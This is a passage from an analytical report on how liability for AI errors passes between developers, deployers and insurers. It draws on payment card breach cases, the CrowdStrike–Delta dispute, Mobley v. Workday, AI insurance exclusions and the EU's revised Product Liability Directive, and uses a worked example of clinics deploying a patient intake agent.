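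Landry's, which runs restaurants, hotels and casinos, had a contract with no such gap. Hackers took card data from its properties between May 2014 and December 2015. Visa charged the acquiring bank, JPMorgan Chase, about $12.5 million. Mastercard charged it about $10.5 million, then reduced that by about $3 million after the bank appealed. The bank then sued Landry's for the remaining amount, about $20 million.

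The Fifth Circuit rejected Landry's argument that the bank had to prove in court that Landry's had broken the security rules. Landry's contract included the networks' rules, which let the networks decide who had broken them, so it was enough that Visa and Mastercard had blamed Landry's and imposed the charges. The court also refused to let Landry's recover the money from Visa and Mastercard, reasoning that Landry's had paid its own debt, not someone else's. The two sides ended their dispute in July 2023, according to Law360's *Paymentech, LLC et al v. Landry's Inc*, more than seven years after the breach.

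| Merchant | Amount in dispute | Term that decided the case | What the merchant owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schnucks | More than $500,000 | A $500,000 cap that also covered its indemnity | $500,000, plus a fine and a fee |
| Spec's | $6.2 million | An exclusion of consequential losses | None of the disputed sum |
| Landry's | About $20 million | An indemnity that named the networks' assessments | The full amount |

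The drafting of the contracts, rather than the merchants' carelessness, explains these results. Investigators faulted both Spec's and Landry's, and in the Schnucks case First Data had not alleged that the merchant was careless. An AI developer that wants its indemnity to hold would need to name the loss it covers and say that no cap or exclusion applies to that loss. Anthropic's terms already exempt indemnities from the cap, so a customer could not limit its payment as Schnucks did.

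The Landry's contract also avoided disputes about the cause by leaving that decision to Visa and Mastercard. The AI industry has no equivalent body. A developer could give itself that role in its contracts, but it would then be deciding whether its own model was to blame. Visa and Mastercard had less of a conflict of interest because they passed on what they collected, apart from a management fee.

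### Whether merchants became more careful

Contractual liability is meant to encourage merchants to invest in security by making them expect to pay for a breach, but the cases give mixed evidence that it does. After the attacks, Spec's separated its card server from the rest of its network and strengthened its encryption. First Data was demanding millions of dollars at the time, but Spec's also had to satisfy the card networks' rules and may have wanted to reassure its customers. The court decided only later that Spec's owed nothing, so the change is little evidence of how a merchant behaves once it knows that a contract protects it.

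Landry's is a less encouraging example. The court describes it as a multi-billion-dollar company, so it could pay, and its contract left it with the whole loss. Yet investigators found that it did not require two-factor authentication for remote access to its corporate network. It also used a shared administrator password that it had not regularly updated. Both problems are cheap to fix compared with $20 million. Perhaps its managers thought a breach very unlikely, or the liability never affected how the staff who ran the network did their work, just as a clinic's indemnity may not affect how carefully a nurse reads the transcripts.

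Only merchants that suffered a breach appear in these cases, so the cases cannot show how many others improved their security and avoided one. A better test would compare merchants that signed broad indemnities with similar merchants that had low liability caps. The Schnucks and Spec's rulings could help, because some merchants suddenly learned from them that they owed less than they had thought.

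The cases also give no sign that liability drove merchants away from cards. Spec's and First Data kept doing business after the attacks, and the Sixth Circuit remarks that nearly all retailers take cards. Most shops would lose more money by refusing cards than from the occasional breach, so they resemble Clinic A. A clinic that gains only a little from its intake agent could give it up far more easily.

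Merchants also have more control over the risk of a card breach than clinics have over the risk of an AI injury. A merchant chooses its own passwords and can meet a published standard, whereas a clinic cannot retrain the model and has no comparable standard for how many transcripts to read. The strict part of the clinic's liability is therefore likely to matter more than it did for these merchants.

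### A vendor that went bankrupt

American Medical Collection Agency (AMCA) collected overdue bills for medical laboratories. Hackers had access to its systems from August 2018 to March 2019, and the breach exposed information about more than 20 million people. Most of them were patients of Quest Diagnostics or LabCorp, both far larger than AMCA. Quest had hired Optum360 to handle its billing, and Optum360 had hired AMCA.

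The company behind AMCA filed for bankruptcy in June 2019. Its main clients had stopped sending it work, and its founder had lent it $2.5 million to help pay for letters telling people about the breach. A company that needed that loan could not have compensated 20 million people or covered its clients' losses. It later settled with a group of state attorneys general for $21 million, but they suspended the payment because of its finances.

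The patients' lawyers turned to the laboratories, and in 2021 a federal judge allowed negligence claims against them to proceed. The laboratories had to pay for their own defense, whatever AMCA had promised its clients.

AMCA's place in the chain resembles that of a contractor that runs a hospital's intake agent. The contractor would be able to honor its indemnity for small mistakes but not for a large one. The case also shows that withdrawal can come too late to prevent harm, since the laboratories stopped using AMCA only after the breach. They might have done better to ask beforehand how a small debt collector would cover the losses from a breach of millions of records.

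### A cap against a very large loss

On 19 July 2024 the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty software update that crashed Windows computers around the world. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights. It put its loss at $500 million, while a lawyer for CrowdStrike said the company's liability should be below $10 million, according to Associated Press' *Delta and CrowdStrike clash over $500 million outage blame* (2024). Delta later put the loss at $550 million, less $50 million saved on fuel, Gizmodo reports.

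By CrowdStrike's figure, Delta would recover at most 2% of its loss, compared with the 0.6% that the clinic could recover. CrowdStrike's contract with Delta also excludes consequential damages, the kind of term that protected Spec's.

Delta and CrowdStrike disagree about what caused Delta's losses, as well as about the contract. CrowdStrike filed its own lawsuit in October 2024, asking a federal court to rule that it owes only what the contract provides. It pointed out that other large airlines were operating almost normally by the next day while Delta struggled for several days, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Even without a cap on liability, a court might have to separate the harm caused by the bad update from the harm caused by Delta's slow recovery. A clinic with no staff ready to take over when its AI agent failed would face the same argument.

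In May 2025, a Georgia state judge allowed much of Delta's lawsuit against CrowdStrike to continue. She ruled that Delta could try to prove gross negligence, according to Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025). Delta alleges that CrowdStrike would have found the error if it had tested the update on a single computer. The judge also let a computer trespass claim proceed. She dismissed the claim that CrowdStrike had misled Delta before they signed their June 2022 agreement, and Delta had already withdrawn its product liability claim, as CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* explains.

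Gross negligence matters because a liability cap that covers ordinary mistakes may not cover extreme ones. CrowdStrike says the judge acknowledged the cap and let the gross negligence claim proceed only because courts give claimants the benefit of the doubt early in a case, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Delta allowed to proceed with lawsuit against CrowdStrike over outage*. CrowdStrike also relies on Georgia's economic loss rule, which limits claims outside the contract for purely financial losses. A similar rule might limit a clinic's attempt to recover from a developer what it had paid a patient, although the patient's own injury is not a purely financial loss.

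The case has not reached trial. CrowdStrike told investors in its report for the quarter ending 30 April 2026 that the two sides were still exchanging evidence. So nearly two years after the outage, Delta still did not know whether it could recover more than the capped amount.

Passengers who sued CrowdStrike over delayed and cancelled flights had even less success. A federal court dismissed their case in June 2025, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in May 2026. According to CrowdStrike, a federal law on airline deregulation blocks state-law claims related to airline services, even when passengers sue a supplier instead of the airline. So a third party that has signed no contract with a vendor may still be unable to recover losses from it.

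A failure can be expensive for a vendor even when its contracts set a low cap on liability. CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note to its accounts, reports $60.1 million in expenses from the outage in the year to January 2025 and $117.7 million in the following year, after insurance. The company spent another $18.1 million in the next three months, for a total of about $196 million. These figures include legal and professional fees, and the company separately offered its customers "commitment packages". It describes its settlement offers to customers as immaterial and says insurance will cover them.

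CrowdStrike thus bore costs from its mistake despite the cap, but $196 million is well under half of what one customer says it lost. It is hard to tell whether a higher cap would have led to better testing. If Delta's allegation is true, the missing precaution cost so little that CrowdStrike had good reason to take it even with the cap, to protect its own business. Caps probably do more to discourage expensive precautions, such as months of extra testing, which a vendor can skip without its customers noticing.

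### Suing an AI vendor directly

Public disputes in which a developer or deployer has demanded payment under an AI indemnity are hard to find. Some demands may have stayed private, since businesses often settle privately or agree to arbitration. An indemnity for third-party claims also applies only when a third party makes a claim, and Whittaker observes that few AI liability cases have reached the courts. The first question is therefore whether injured people can hold the vendor liable.

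The most advanced case on this point is *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, in the Northern District of California. Workday sells software that employers use to sort job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in 2023 and says that employers using its software rejected him for more than 100 jobs. In a July 2024 order, Judge Rita Lin let him argue that Workday was the employers' legal *agent*, meaning that it acted on their behalf, so he did not need to show that Workday was his employer.

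The judge relied on Mobley's allegation that the software recommended some candidates and rejected others. As the law firm Epstein Becker Green summarises the order, this would mean employers had handed over part of a job they traditionally did themselves. The case for treating Workday as their agent would have been weaker if the software had only applied the employers' own criteria mechanically. The judge dismissed a claim that Workday had aided and abetted discrimination.

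In June 2026 the judge ruled that Workday must also face claims under California law, including those from applicants outside the state, because it allegedly directed the conduct from its California headquarters. She let a disability claim proceed too. Workday denies wrongdoing and says its technology looks only at job qualifications. Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, reports that employers rejected about 1.1 billion applications using Workday's tools in the relevant period.

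More than 15,000 people have joined the age discrimination part of the case. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up that group and not to let other applicants sue as a class. It called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). Workday says that two different companies built the three features at issue and each customer switches them on and configures them. The court will hear its request to break up the age group on 9 March 2027 (Mills, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, 2026).

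No court has yet found Workday liable, so the case shows only that a vendor may have to defend itself against people who never signed its contract. It is also unclear whether the reasoning would apply to physical injuries, because Mobley's claims rest on discrimination statutes. A clinic that lets an AI agent sort its patients also hands over a traditional task, but an injured patient would have to persuade a court to extend the reasoning to negligence or some other ground.

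A successful claim against the vendor would not release its customers from liability. Sellers quotes a lawyer's view that the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission holds employers responsible for their vendors' mistakes. A job applicant may therefore be able to sue either the vendor or the employer, and whichever pays may seek reimbursement from the other.

If Workday lost, any indemnities from its customers would become valuable but could be difficult to collect. The proposed classes cover hundreds of employers over six years. Workday's best defence is that every customer used the software differently, but those differences would also make it harder to show how much of the total each one owed. Workday might have to prove what each employer switched on, which applicants that employer turned away and what its contract said at the time. For a small employer's share, the legal fees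 could exceed the amount recovered.

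## Whether deployers can insure the liability they take on

A clinic that could not pay a $10 million claim from its own assets can buy insurance that will pay it. This protects the patient, and also the developer if the policy covers the indemnity. The effect on the clinic's care is less clear, because a fully insured clinic loses nothing when an error happens. The premium it pays encourages care only if the amount depends on what the clinic does.

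### What a premium does to the clinics' choices

Suppose again that each of the three clinics has $3 million in assets, and leave aside the automatic check the developer could build into the agent. Each clinic must now buy insurance for the full $10 million before it can use the agent, perhaps because the developer's licence requires it. Insurers compete and charge exactly what they expect to pay out.

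If the insurer can see whether a nurse reviews the transcripts, it charges $100,000 a year to a clinic that reviews and $400,000 to one that does not. Review costs $150,000 and lowers the premium by $300,000, so any clinic that deploys the agent pays for review. Clinics A and B deploy the agent, and Clinic C gives it up because review and the premium together cost more than the agent is worth to the clinic. Clinics that could pay their liability in full made the same choices.

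If the insurer cannot tell whether clinics do the review, a clinic that had paid the $100,000 premium would save $150,000 by dropping the review, and the insurer would lose $300,000 a year on average. Economists call this problem *moral hazard*. Because the insurer expects it, it charges everyone $400,000. Only Clinic A will pay that much, and it has no reason to review.

| Insurance | Premium | Clinics that deploy | Review | Society's gain |
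|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full cover, and the insurer can see the review | $100,000 | A and B | Yes | $400,000 |
| Full cover, and the insurer cannot see the review | $400,000 | A | No | $200,000 |
| None, or a policy that excludes AI errors | None for this risk | A, B and C | No | –$100,000 |

Even an insurer that knows nothing about the clinics' habits does some good, because its premium stops two clinics from using an agent they would not review. The improvement comes entirely from the lower activity level.

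The clinics would not buy this insurance just to save money. An uninsured clinic with $3 million expects to lose $120,000 a year if it skips the review, while the review and full insurance together cost $250,000. An owner who fears bankruptcy might pay for some insurance, but only enough to protect the $3 million.

Insurers have other ways to encourage care, but these work badly for poor firms. One is a deductible, the part of each loss that the customer pays. A clinic pays for review only if it has more than $5 million to lose, so the deductible would have to be larger than that. A clinic with $3 million couldn't pay a deductible that large, though one with $10 million could.

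An insurer could instead make review a condition of the policy, and refuse to pay if it discovered after an error that the clinic had skipped it. Skipping review would save the clinic $150,000 and expose it to a 4% chance of losing its $3 million, an expected loss of $120,000. The clinic would therefore skip the review, and the insurer would owe nothing if a patient were injured. To change the clinic's behaviour, the insurer has to check during the year, while it can still raise the premium or cancel the policy.

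Clinic B gains at most $50,000 a year from the agent, so it will stop using it if these inspections and the insurer's overheads add more than that to the premium.

Insurance also makes a clinic worth suing, even if the clinic itself could pay no more than the patient's legal costs. *LawAI Research Notes I* cites an analysis by the research organisation RAND which found that injured people and their lawyers are more likely to pursue defendants with "deep pockets". Some of the extra claims will be weak, but others will be good claims that nobody would have brought against an uninsured clinic.

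### Liability that exists only because of a contract

Business liability policies commonly exclude liability that the policyholder has taken on by contract. An insurer can estimate how often a clinic will injure its patients, but it does not know what liability the clinic will accept in contracts it signs during the year.

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which belongs to the data company Verisk, writes the standard wording on which most American general liability policies rest. These policies cover a business against claims for injury and property damage. ISO's *Commercial General Liability Coverage Form* (2006) excludes injuries for which the business must pay "by reason of the assumption of liability in a contract or agreement". It makes two exceptions:

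- The exclusion does not apply to liability that the business would have had without the contract.
- It does not apply to liability assumed in an "insured contract", provided the injury happens after the parties sign.

The usual definition of an "insured contract" includes any business agreement in which the customer takes on another party's tort liability for injury to a third person. Insurance Practice's *Section 10.9 Exclusion b—Contractual Liability Exclusion* (2015), citing Missouri cases, explains that the exclusion applies to promises to indemnify someone else, not to the customer's own breach of contract. At least one state supreme court has also applied the exclusion to a claim for breach of contract.

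If a patient sues the clinic for its own carelessness, the exclusion does not apply, because the clinic would be liable to her without any contract. If she sues the developer and the developer claims on a general indemnity, the clinic owes the money only because it signed the licence. The exception for insured contracts may then help the clinic, since the developer's liability to the patient is in tort. The exception can also cover the developer's legal fees, but those fees count as damages under the form and use up part of the policy's limit.

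A standard general liability policy can therefore cover a no-fault indemnity for a patient's injury. But such policies often exclude injuries from professional services such as medical care. Clinics insure those injuries under a separate malpractice policy, which may exclude contractual liability without the same exceptions.

P.F. Chang's, an American restaurant chain, had a cyber policy without the exception it needed. It paid Federal Insurance $134,052 a year, and Federal promised to cover "direct loss, legal liability, and consequential loss" from security breaches, according to Risk & Insurance's *Legal Spotlight* (2016). In June 2014 the chain learned that hackers had stolen about 60,000 customers' card numbers. Federal paid more than $1.7 million of the resulting costs, according to Simpson Thacher's *Arizona district court rules that cyber policy does not cover assessments* (2016).

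Like the merchants in the payment card cases, P.F. Chang's had agreed to repay its processor for charges from the card networks. Mastercard charged the processor $1,929,921.57, P.F. Chang's repaid the processor, and Federal refused to reimburse P.F. Chang's.

Ropes & Gray's *Federal court decision underscores need to review insurance coverage for cyber risks* (2016) describes the ruling that followed. P.F. Chang's policy excluded any loss arising from "liability assumed by any Insured under any contract or agreement". A federal trial court in Arizona held that such exclusions apply to a promise to indemnify someone else, and that the company owed the charges entirely because of its contract with the processor. The court also found no evidence that the company had expected the policy to cover the charges.

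The ruling left P.F. Chang's with roughly half the cost of the data breach, the part it had promised to pay on another party's behalf. The insurer paid the rest, which covered the investigation and litigation. An AI indemnity could split the cost of a patient's injury in the same way.

| Claim against the clinic | Contractual exclusion in ISO's general liability form | Exclusion like the one in P.F. Chang's policy |
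|---|---|---|
| The patient sues the clinic for its own carelessness | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| The developer demands repayment of damages for the patient's injury | Does not apply if the licence is an insured contract | Applies |
| The developer demands repayment of damages for defamation by the agent | Applies, because this part of the form has no exception for insured contracts | Applies |
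| The developer demands repayment of damages for a purely financial loss | Irrelevant, because the form covers only injury and property damage | Applies |

The P.F. Chang's case is a limited precedent. One trial court decided it under Arizona law and on the wording of one policy, and the parties settled before an appeals court could rule, according to Perkins Coie (2017). The law firm adds that P.F. Chang's should have asked for an exception to the exclusion. A clinic could show its insurer the indemnity and ask for such an exception before signing the licence. The insurer would then have to price the risk of carelessness by the developer as well as the clinic, although it may know nothing about how the developer tests its models.

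A clinic without that exception is insured against its own negligence but not against the strict part of its liability. If its insurer checks for review, the clinic still has a good reason to pay for that review. But when a careful nurse misses an error and the developer has to pay the patient, the developer can recover no more than the clinic's own $3 million under the indemnity. A developer that asks only whether its customers have liability insurance could easily miss this gap in coverage.

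### How standard policies treat AI

For years, ordinary business policies did not mention AI, and insurers paid for losses involving it if the policy would otherwise have covered them. Coverage lawyers call this "silent AI" (Lyons 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). Such cover is uncertain because the parties may disagree after a loss about what the policy's wording means.

*RAND Read The Filings* (Hinton, 2026) describes a study of insurers' regulatory filings that Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of RAND published in September 2026. They sorted insurers into those that exclude AI losses, those that expressly cover them, and, the largest group, those whose policies do neither.

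Insurers that want to exclude AI risks can use standard ISO forms that took effect in January 2026. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, gives Verisk's description of three of them. The broadest, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" (which includes defamation) arising out of generative AI. CG 40 48 removes cover only for personal and advertising injury. CG 35 08 applies to injuries and damage from a business's products and finished work.

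ISO defines generative AI as a machine-based learning system or model, trained on data, that can create content or responses. An intake agent that questions patients fits this definition. If a clinic's policy included CG 40 47, it would not pay for an injury caused by the agent, whether the patient sued the clinic or the developer claimed under the clinic's indemnity. The exceptions to the contractual exclusion would not restore coverage.

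The words "arising out of" can make an AI exclusion broad. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) gives the example of a builder who uses AI only for one cost estimate on a job. A later claim about that job could still fall within the exclusion.

Rosanes also reports the most specific figures on how far the exclusions have spread. Trades Coverage, a company that sells insurance to contractors, searched state filings up to 31 July 2026 and found 4,078 "state-level records" of generative AI exclusions, 2,369 of them already in force. About 97% of the 4,078 concerned policies that small businesses commonly buy, including general liability, umbrella and excess policies (which add to the limits of other policies), small-business packages, and errors and omissions policies, which cover mistakes in professional work.

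These figures count records, not policies. Each record appears to be an entry from an insurer's filing in one state, so an insurer that filed the same form in 20 states would account for at least 20 records. An insurer with an exclusion in force may use it but has not necessarily added it to every policy. AIG, for example, obtained permission for an AI exclusion but has said it has no current plans to use it. RAND found no data on how many insurers have adopted the ISO exclusions, so nobody can yet say what share of clinics have one.

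Regulators have mostly let insurers exclude AI losses. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, cites a report that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of requests for such exclusions by April 2026. It adds that ISO confirmed in July that it was drafting further exclusions for agentic AI. A lawyer Jergler interviewed expects insurers to start using the exclusions they have filed.

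W.R. Berkley, a large commercial insurer, has written a much broader exclusion for policies that cover directors and officers, professional errors, and the managers of employee benefit plans. It applies to any "actual or alleged use" of AI. CSIS points out that a claimant might trigger it merely by asserting that AI was involved. A business that had used no AI could then lose its cover.

A deployer may also have trouble getting coverage under its other policies. The law firm Honigman's *The AI Insurance Gap and What It Means for Technology Contracts* explains that technology errors and omissions insurance is for companies that supply technology to others, which a clinic does not do. Cyber policies focus on stolen data and network security. A clinic's malpractice policy may exclude claims arising from reliance on someone else's AI tool. The firm considers health care especially exposed because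 AI is already part of so much clinical work.

A table reproduced by CSIS is weaker evidence of a general retreat by insurers than it looks. The table, by the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's research body, compares 14 kinds of AI risk with eight kinds of policy and marks 90 of the 112 combinations as "excluded". Most of it would have looked the same before AI, because nobody expects a cyber policy to cover patent infringement or an employment policy to cover a crash. The same table lists bodily injury from AI defects as still available under product liability and general liability policies. That is the risk that matters most to the clinics, and CG 40 47 removes cover for it.

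Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, think that worries about insuring AI will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They argue that existing policies already cover AI liability without mentioning it, and that cover that explicitly includes AI will grow as cyber insurance did, which started small and became a $16.6 billion business in the United States. They may be right about the long run, but clinics are signing AI contracts now, and CSIS estimates that cyber insurance took roughly 20 years to mature.

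The gap also weakens the case for strict liability. In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, Geistfeld writes that the mainstream argument for making commercial AI distributors strictly liable relies on their liability insurance to compensate victims. Geistfeld thinks this argument is biased in favour of strict liability. An indemnity from a small deployer relies even more heavily on insurance, because the deployer has little else to pay with.

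### What the new AI policies cover

A small market in policies written for AI has grown up alongside the exclusions. The following are among the best known.

| Policy | What it covers | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Armilla | Hallucinations, underperformance and breaches of regulations | Up to $25 million per customer |
| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) | A wide range of failures by AI agents | Up to $50 million per customer, tied to an audit against AIUC's own standard |
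| Munich Re's aiSure | A model that performs worse than an agreed target | Insurer and customer first agree how to measure accuracy or errors |
| Testudo | Lawsuits over generative AI | For medium and large companies that deploy it |
| AXA XL's addition to its cyber policy | Poisoned training data, misuse of data rights and breaches of the EU's AI Act | For companies with their own generative models, not users of services such as ChatGPT |

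Either of the published limits would pay for one $10 million error at a clinic. But a clinic that licenses an agent from someone else would probably not qualify for the AXA XL coverage. CSIS thinks this coverage leaves out the customers most likely to need it. Insurers find it easier to inspect a company that controls its own model. A clinic may be more like the customers of HSB, a Munich Re company that launched an AI liability policy for small businesses in March 2026.

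Insurers' descriptions of these products may not match what the policies pay. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 26 insurance products and exclusions with 55 kinds of AI threat. Of the 461 combinations on which insurers had taken a public position, they classed 53% as expressly covered, 28% as silent and 20% as excluded. They treat the 53% as an upper limit because they relied partly on marketing pages, and the contracts would probably support fewer claims. P.F. Chang's insurer, for example, advertised wide protection against data breaches, but the policy contained the exclusion.

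A clinic that bought one of these AI policies would have to check for the same exclusion. A policy can cover hallucinations in general but exclude hallucination claims that the clinic must pay only because it promised to indemnify the developer.

The developer has a similar problem if it asks to be an "additional insured" on the clinic's policy, which lets it claim directly from the clinic's insurer. Honigman warns customers that this status is worth nothing if their vendor's policy excludes AI risks, and the same applies to a developer relying on its customer's policy. The clinic's certificate of insurance would not show such an exclusion.

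Honigman describes uptake of the new products as limited. RAND found no separate AI policies in the "admitted" market, where state regulators license insurers and review their policy forms, so a small clinic may need a specialist broker to find one.

None of the insurance products that Leung and colleagues examined covers a failure of one widely used model that causes losses at many insured companies at once. An insurer covering 1,000 clinics could budget for about $100 million in unrelated claims a year, as a developer could. If one faulty update caused errors at 200 of those clinics, the insurer would owe $2 billion. Leung and colleagues regard this risk of simultaneous losses as the one new problem in insuring AI. The insurer can reduce the risk by covering clinics that use different models, but only a few companies make the leading models.

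Developers face the same limit. CSIS cites a report that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, which 30 errors of this size would use up. If OpenAI cannot buy enough insurance to cover many customers' accidents, that helps explain why developers want indemnities, and it is a reason to doubt that a clinic can insure the same risk more cheaply.

### How little insurers know about deployers' losses

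To set a fair premium, an insurer needs to know how often deployers injure people and how much those injuries cost. RAND looked for this information in public databases. It found 713 incidents involving generative AI, of which 599 concerned misinformation and deepfakes, and 249 lawsuits, of which 150 concerned intellectual property or how developers had trained their models.

That leaves 114 incidents and 99 lawsuits for all other kinds of harm, and some of those involve developers, not deployers. Sellers (2026), in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*, concludes that deployers "barely register" in the data. A copyright suit over pirated books does not help estimate how often an intake agent will put a patient with chest pain in the wrong queue.

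Deployers may cause little harm, or their accidents may go unrecorded. A public database can include a misdirected patient only if someone notices the agent's part in the error and makes it public. *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports the insurer Allianz as saying that confirmed AI losses are low, but that many AI losses are in its records under other labels, such as cyber or product liability. Most insurers cannot yet track them. The head of Allianz's new AI claims centre calls the confirmed losses "just the tip of the iceberg". His role gives him an interest in saying so, and he says himself that the evidence is missing.

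Estimates of the number of AI lawsuits differ widely. Honigman cites a study by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re and Testudo that found more than 700 American generative AI suits by early 2025, almost three times RAND's figure. Testudo sells AI insurance, so it benefits if businesses fear being sued. The two counts may also be based on different definitions of an AI lawsuit.

The clinic example shows why a lack of data raises prices. Suppose an insurer covers 100 clinics that all review their transcripts, and none makes a serious error in the first year. A clean year would occur 37% of the time if the true risk were 1% and 13% of the time if it were 2%, so the insurer cannot tell from this result which risk is correct. If the insurer charges for the higher risk, the premium is $200,000. Clinic B, which also pays for review, would then stop using the agent even though its true risk is low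 enough to justify keeping it.

Clinics will also know things about their own risk that the insurer doesn't. Suppose half of them face a 0.5% yearly risk after review because their patients are mostly healthy, and the other half face 1.5%. An insurer that can't tell them apart charges $100,000, twice the expected losses of the safer clinics. If those clinics decline to buy, the insurer has to raise its premium to $150,000 for the rest, a problem known as *adverse selection*. In a Geneva Association survey, businesses that use generative AI heavily or have already had serious incidents tended to report more interest in insurance, which hints at this problem.

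The same survey found that more than 90% of businesses want cover for AI risks and over two thirds would pay at least 10% more in premiums to get it. This is weak evidence of a large market, because respondents did not have to pay. A 10% increase in a small clinic's ordinary premium could also fall far short of the $100,000 it would cost to insure its AI risk.

Insurers do not yet agree on which policy should cover an AI loss. A September report from AXA XL and the consultancy S-RM describes four scenarios, including a defective output that causes a third party's loss, and states that each triggers different policies. *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (Hinton, 2026) notes that the report does not identify those policies. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, has warned that broad AI exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions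 in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Marsh earns money by arranging insurance, so it has an interest in insurers offering cover.

### Whether insurers make their customers safer

An insurer that pays for accidents has a reason to prevent them, so some people expect insurers to act as private safety regulators for AI. CSIS makes this case at length. American fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and its model codes became the basis of local building rules. Car insurers paid for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, whose crash tests have influenced car design for decades. In both cases, insurers had information from many accidents and could encourage precautions that a single customer might not have discovered.

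Some AI insurers already ask for precautions. AIUC ties its cover to an audit, Munich Re has evaluated an AI mortgage-screening tool it insures, and underwriters at Beazley ask about a customer's AI governance before offering cover. Checks like these could produce the $100,000 premium in the clinic example. But the companies have not shown that the checks reduce their customers' accidents, and AIUC profits from businesses accepting its standard as well as from selling them insurance.

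Cyber insurance is a discouraging precedent. In a 2025 study reported by CSIS, the legal scholar Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity researcher Josephine Wolff conclude that cyber insurers largely failed as regulators. Insurers competed on price and coverage rather than on improving security. They set shallow requirements and enforced them inconsistently. They also routinely reimbursed ransom payments, which arguably financed further attacks.

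CSIS accepts this criticism, although the same paper credits cyber underwriters with determining what corporate security looked like in practice. Both statements can be true if insurers changed what companies bought and documented without making them much safer. CSIS blames the failure on missing tools, since insurers could not see inside their customers' systems and never pooled their incident data. It calls for independent verification of AI safeguards and a public database of AI incidents. Schwarcz and Wolff likewise want regulators to require standardised incident reports.

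Better tools would help, but precautions are harder for an AI insurer to verify than for a fire insurer. An inspector can test a sprinkler. At a clinic, an inspector can confirm that a nurse opened every transcript, but not that she would have noticed a mistake. If she caught only a third of the errors, as the physicians in one of the earlier experiments did, the review would not be worth its cost. An insurer that required the review could discover this only by comparing losses across many clinics.

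Competition may also discourage insurers from studying which kinds of review are effective. An insurer that spent heavily on this research would have to charge more, and its rivals could copy the results once it wrote them into its policies. Fire insurers solved this problem by paying for shared institutions, but the AI insurance market is still small, and its start-ups sell competing standards.

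CSIS argues that insurers are already regulating AI "by withdrawal", because many businesses effectively cannot do what they cannot insure. This is true of businesses that have assets to protect or must show customers proof of insurance. If Clinic B had $10 million, insurance at $100,000 would turn its uncertain gain into a steady $50,000 a year. Without insurance, a cautious owner would give up the agent.

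A clinic with $3 million and the same contract has less to lose. If nobody demands proof of insurance, it can keep using the agent without review, as all three clinics do when no policy covers AI errors. Insurance exclusions for AI errors would then drive out some of the deployers most able to pay for an accident and most likely to take care, leaving more of the work to firms that can neither pay nor take care.

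## Laws and liability rules that limit passing the loss down

A general indemnity can leave a clinic paying for errors it could not have prevented, and it can leave a patient without compensation if the clinic has no money. To avoid either result, legislators can change whom the injured person may sue, which contract terms courts enforce, or who must show that they can pay. A law that changes one of these often leaves the others unchanged, as the EU's new rules on defective products do.

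### Whom the injured person can sue

The revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (European Parliament and Council, 2024), makes manufacturers strictly liable for injuries caused by defective products that reach the EU market after 8 December 2026. The 1985 Directive still covers an AI agent that went on sale before then, even if it injures someone in 2028.

The European Parliament and Council's new *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) lists software as a product. According to its recitals, which give the legislators' reasons, this includes AI systems and applies whether customers install the software or use it over the internet. Open-source software is exempt only if its author supplies it outside any commercial activity, so a company that gives a model away as part of its business may still be liable for it.

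The recitals also exclude information from the definition of a product. In a 2021 case against the Austrian publisher Krone, the EU's Court of Justice held that bad health advice did not make a printed newspaper a defective product. A developer might argue that a chatbot's wrong answer is also only information. That argument is weaker for the intake agent, which gives the patient information but also puts her in a queue.

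Who counts as the manufacturer depends on how the clinic obtained the agent.

| How the clinic obtained the agent | Who can be liable to the patient under the Directive |
|---|---|
| It bought a finished agent from an integrator | The integrator, and the developer too if a defect in the model made the agent defective |
| It built the agent itself on a developer's model | Probably the clinic, and the developer on the same condition |
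| It bought an agent and made it riskier by changing its purpose, without the maker's consent | The clinic, which the Directive then treats as a manufacturer |
| It bought an agent from a maker outside the EU | The maker, and also any importer or authorised representative in the EU |

The second row follows from a definition of "manufacturer" that includes anyone who develops a product for their own use. A clinic that assembles its own agent may save a licence fee but take on a manufacturer's liability. A firm that sells someone else's agent under its own brand takes on the same liability, although ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that this covers harm to people and not money the agent loses. The Directive also does not cover discrimination or breaches of privacy.

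A clinic that only uses a finished agent is not liable under the Directive, though it may still be liable for negligence under national law. If several manufacturers are liable, the patient can collect the whole sum from any of them. The clinic's carelessness does not reduce what they owe her, so if the agent was defective and the nurse missed the error, the patient can still recover her full $10 million from the integrator or the developer.

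The patient must first show that the agent was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, so not every error counts. The developer could argue that it sold the agent for use with human review, and that a 1% yearly risk is as low as anyone could expect. The patient could reply that nurses foreseeably miss things. If the technology makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, she need only show that one was likely, and the court must then presume it unless the defendant proves otherwise. The European Parliament and Council add that she need not explain how the AI system works.

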